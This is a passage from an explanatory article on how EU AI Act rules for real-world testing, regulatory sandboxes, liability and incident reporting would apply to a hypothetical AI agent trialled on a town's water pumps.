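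Advisory mode meets the condition much more easily, because an operator can disregard a recommendation before anything happens.

### Whether shadow mode counts

Shadow mode could count as real-world testing, because the agent works outside a laboratory on data from real pumps and the definition doesn't require its decisions to take effect. If it does, the vendor needs a plan and approval even though the agent can't change anything. The reversibility condition would be met automatically, since the utility disregards every decision.

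But the definition also requires testing a system "for its intended purpose", and this agent's purpose is to run pumps, which it doesn't do in shadow mode. If shadow mode isn't real-world testing, the general exemption covers it and the vendor can continue it indefinitely. This seems the better reading, because shadow mode puts no customer's supply at risk. Applying the twelve-month limit would stop a utility from watching the agent through two winters, and might lead it to give the agent live control sooner. Even two winters of shadow data wouldn't show what would have happened if the agent's decisions had been carried out.

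### Regulatory sandboxes and who pays for damage

A provider can instead test in a regulatory sandbox under Article 57. This is a programme in which an authority agrees a plan with the provider, supervises the work and advises on how to comply. Each member state must have at least one sandbox by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original deadline.

| | Trial under Article 60 | Sandbox under Article 57 |
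|---|---|---|
| Authority's role | Approves the plan or stays silent for 30 days | Agrees the plan, supervises and advises |
| Decision on the application | Usually within 30 days | Within three months |
| Length | Six months, plus up to six more | Depends on the project, and the authority can extend it |
| Fines under the Act | No special protection | None for a provider that follows the plan and guidance in good faith |
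| Damage to others | Provider liable under existing law | Provider liable under existing law |

At the end, the provider gets a report on the results, which regulators must take into account in the provider's favour when they assess the finished product. The authority must also publish annual reports on its sandbox, or summaries of them, that cover incidents and lessons learned. A utility could therefore learn from another utility's trial, which it can't count on being able to do under Article 60.

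Authorities must check that real-world tests inside a sandbox also comply with Article 60, according to SpringLex's *Supervision of testing in real world conditions by market surveillance authorities* (2024), a copy of the Act's original text. The doubts about consent and reversibility therefore remain when a test takes place in a sandbox.

A sandbox lets providers reuse personal data collected for another purpose, such as household water-meter readings taken for billing, if the project serves an important public interest. But using the data must not lead to decisions that affect the people it describes. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) calls this condition "particularly challenging". A pump schedule based on household readings would affect every household that supplied them, so a strict authority might let the agent learn from the readings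 but not act on them.

If the trial bursts a main, the provider is liable under existing EU or national law. The Act doesn't create a new right to compensation, and it leaves open whether the utility is also liable. Nor does it help a resident with a flooded cellar prove that the agent was to blame. If the district averages two bursts in three months and has four during a three-month trial, the increase could easily be chance, since four or more would occur about one time in seven without the agent. The utility should therefore log every command and pressure reading, and its agreement with the vendor should make the log available to anyone who claims damage.

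### What the provider must report

If a serious incident occurs during a real-world test, the provider must report it to the authority. The provider must also act immediately to prevent further harm or, failing that, suspend or end the test. Australia is still considering whether to make AI developers report such incidents.

An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly causes any of the following:

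- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "irreversible" excludes many disruptions. If the agent leaves the district without water for a day and the utility then restores the supply, the disruption is serious but arguably not irreversible. The provider would have to report it only if it also harmed someone's health, caused serious damage or breached fundamental rights. A near miss, in which an operator stops the agent just before a tank runs dry, doesn't have to be reported either, although the authority could learn a lot from it.

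This fits badly with the rules for approving trials. If an authority allowed only trials whose effects were fully reversible, a trial that kept to its plan could never cause a reportable disruption of infrastructure. The authority would do better to add its own list of reportable events to the plan, such as every loss of supply and every time an operator takes over from the agent.

### What applies before December 2027

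| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the exemption for testing |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, including Article 60 and incident reporting |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each member state to have a sandbox |
| 2 December 2027 | Main duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, including infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | Main duties for AI in regulated products |

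Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* confirms that the Omnibus's new testing provisions became applicable on 2 August 2026. But the Omnibus postponed Article 6, which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, to December 2027, so it is uncertain whether a vendor must already follow Article 60. An authority could argue that Article 60 refers to Annex III directly, without relying on Article 6, but a vendor could reply that no system is legally high-risk yet.

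Until then, ignoring Article 60 may have few consequences under the Act. The trial might count as putting the agent into service, but the main duties for high-risk systems in service don't apply yet.

The Omnibus also gives vendors a reason to deploy early. A system lawfully in service before December 2027 is exempt from those duties until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Parliament and Council explain that one unit in service by then is enough to exempt the whole model. A vendor that installed its pump agent at a single waterworks in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design to others without meeting the new requirements. It is unclear whether monthly retraining would count as a significant change, or whether a town's water company is a public authority.

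### Whether the rules are too strict or too loose

The consent condition gives critics a strong argument that the rules deter useful trials. A vendor's lawyers can't rule out that 20,000 people must agree, and can't be sure that a pressure change is reversible. The vendor may keep testing in a simulator, test outside the EU, or launch the product without a trial, in which case residents face the same agent with less supervision. The twelve-month limit also makes it hard to study wear, which may take years to appear.

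Others could object that the rules permit too much. If an authority is too busy to read a plan and doesn't respond, the plan is approved by default, and an extension requires only a notice. Residents probably have no say. No independent engineer has to check the operating limits or the fallback, and a market surveillance authority may know little about pumps. The rules also don't cover trials of an agent that is already on the market, which each new waterworks would need.

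The second objection seems more serious for infrastructure, because a utility can probably work around the first by getting legal advice and informal approval from the authority. Both objections come largely from rules that suit AI systems making decisions about individuals, such as job applicants, who can refuse to take part and later ask for a new decision. For a shared water supply, legislators could replace individual consent with public notice and require explicit approval from someone who understands the network.
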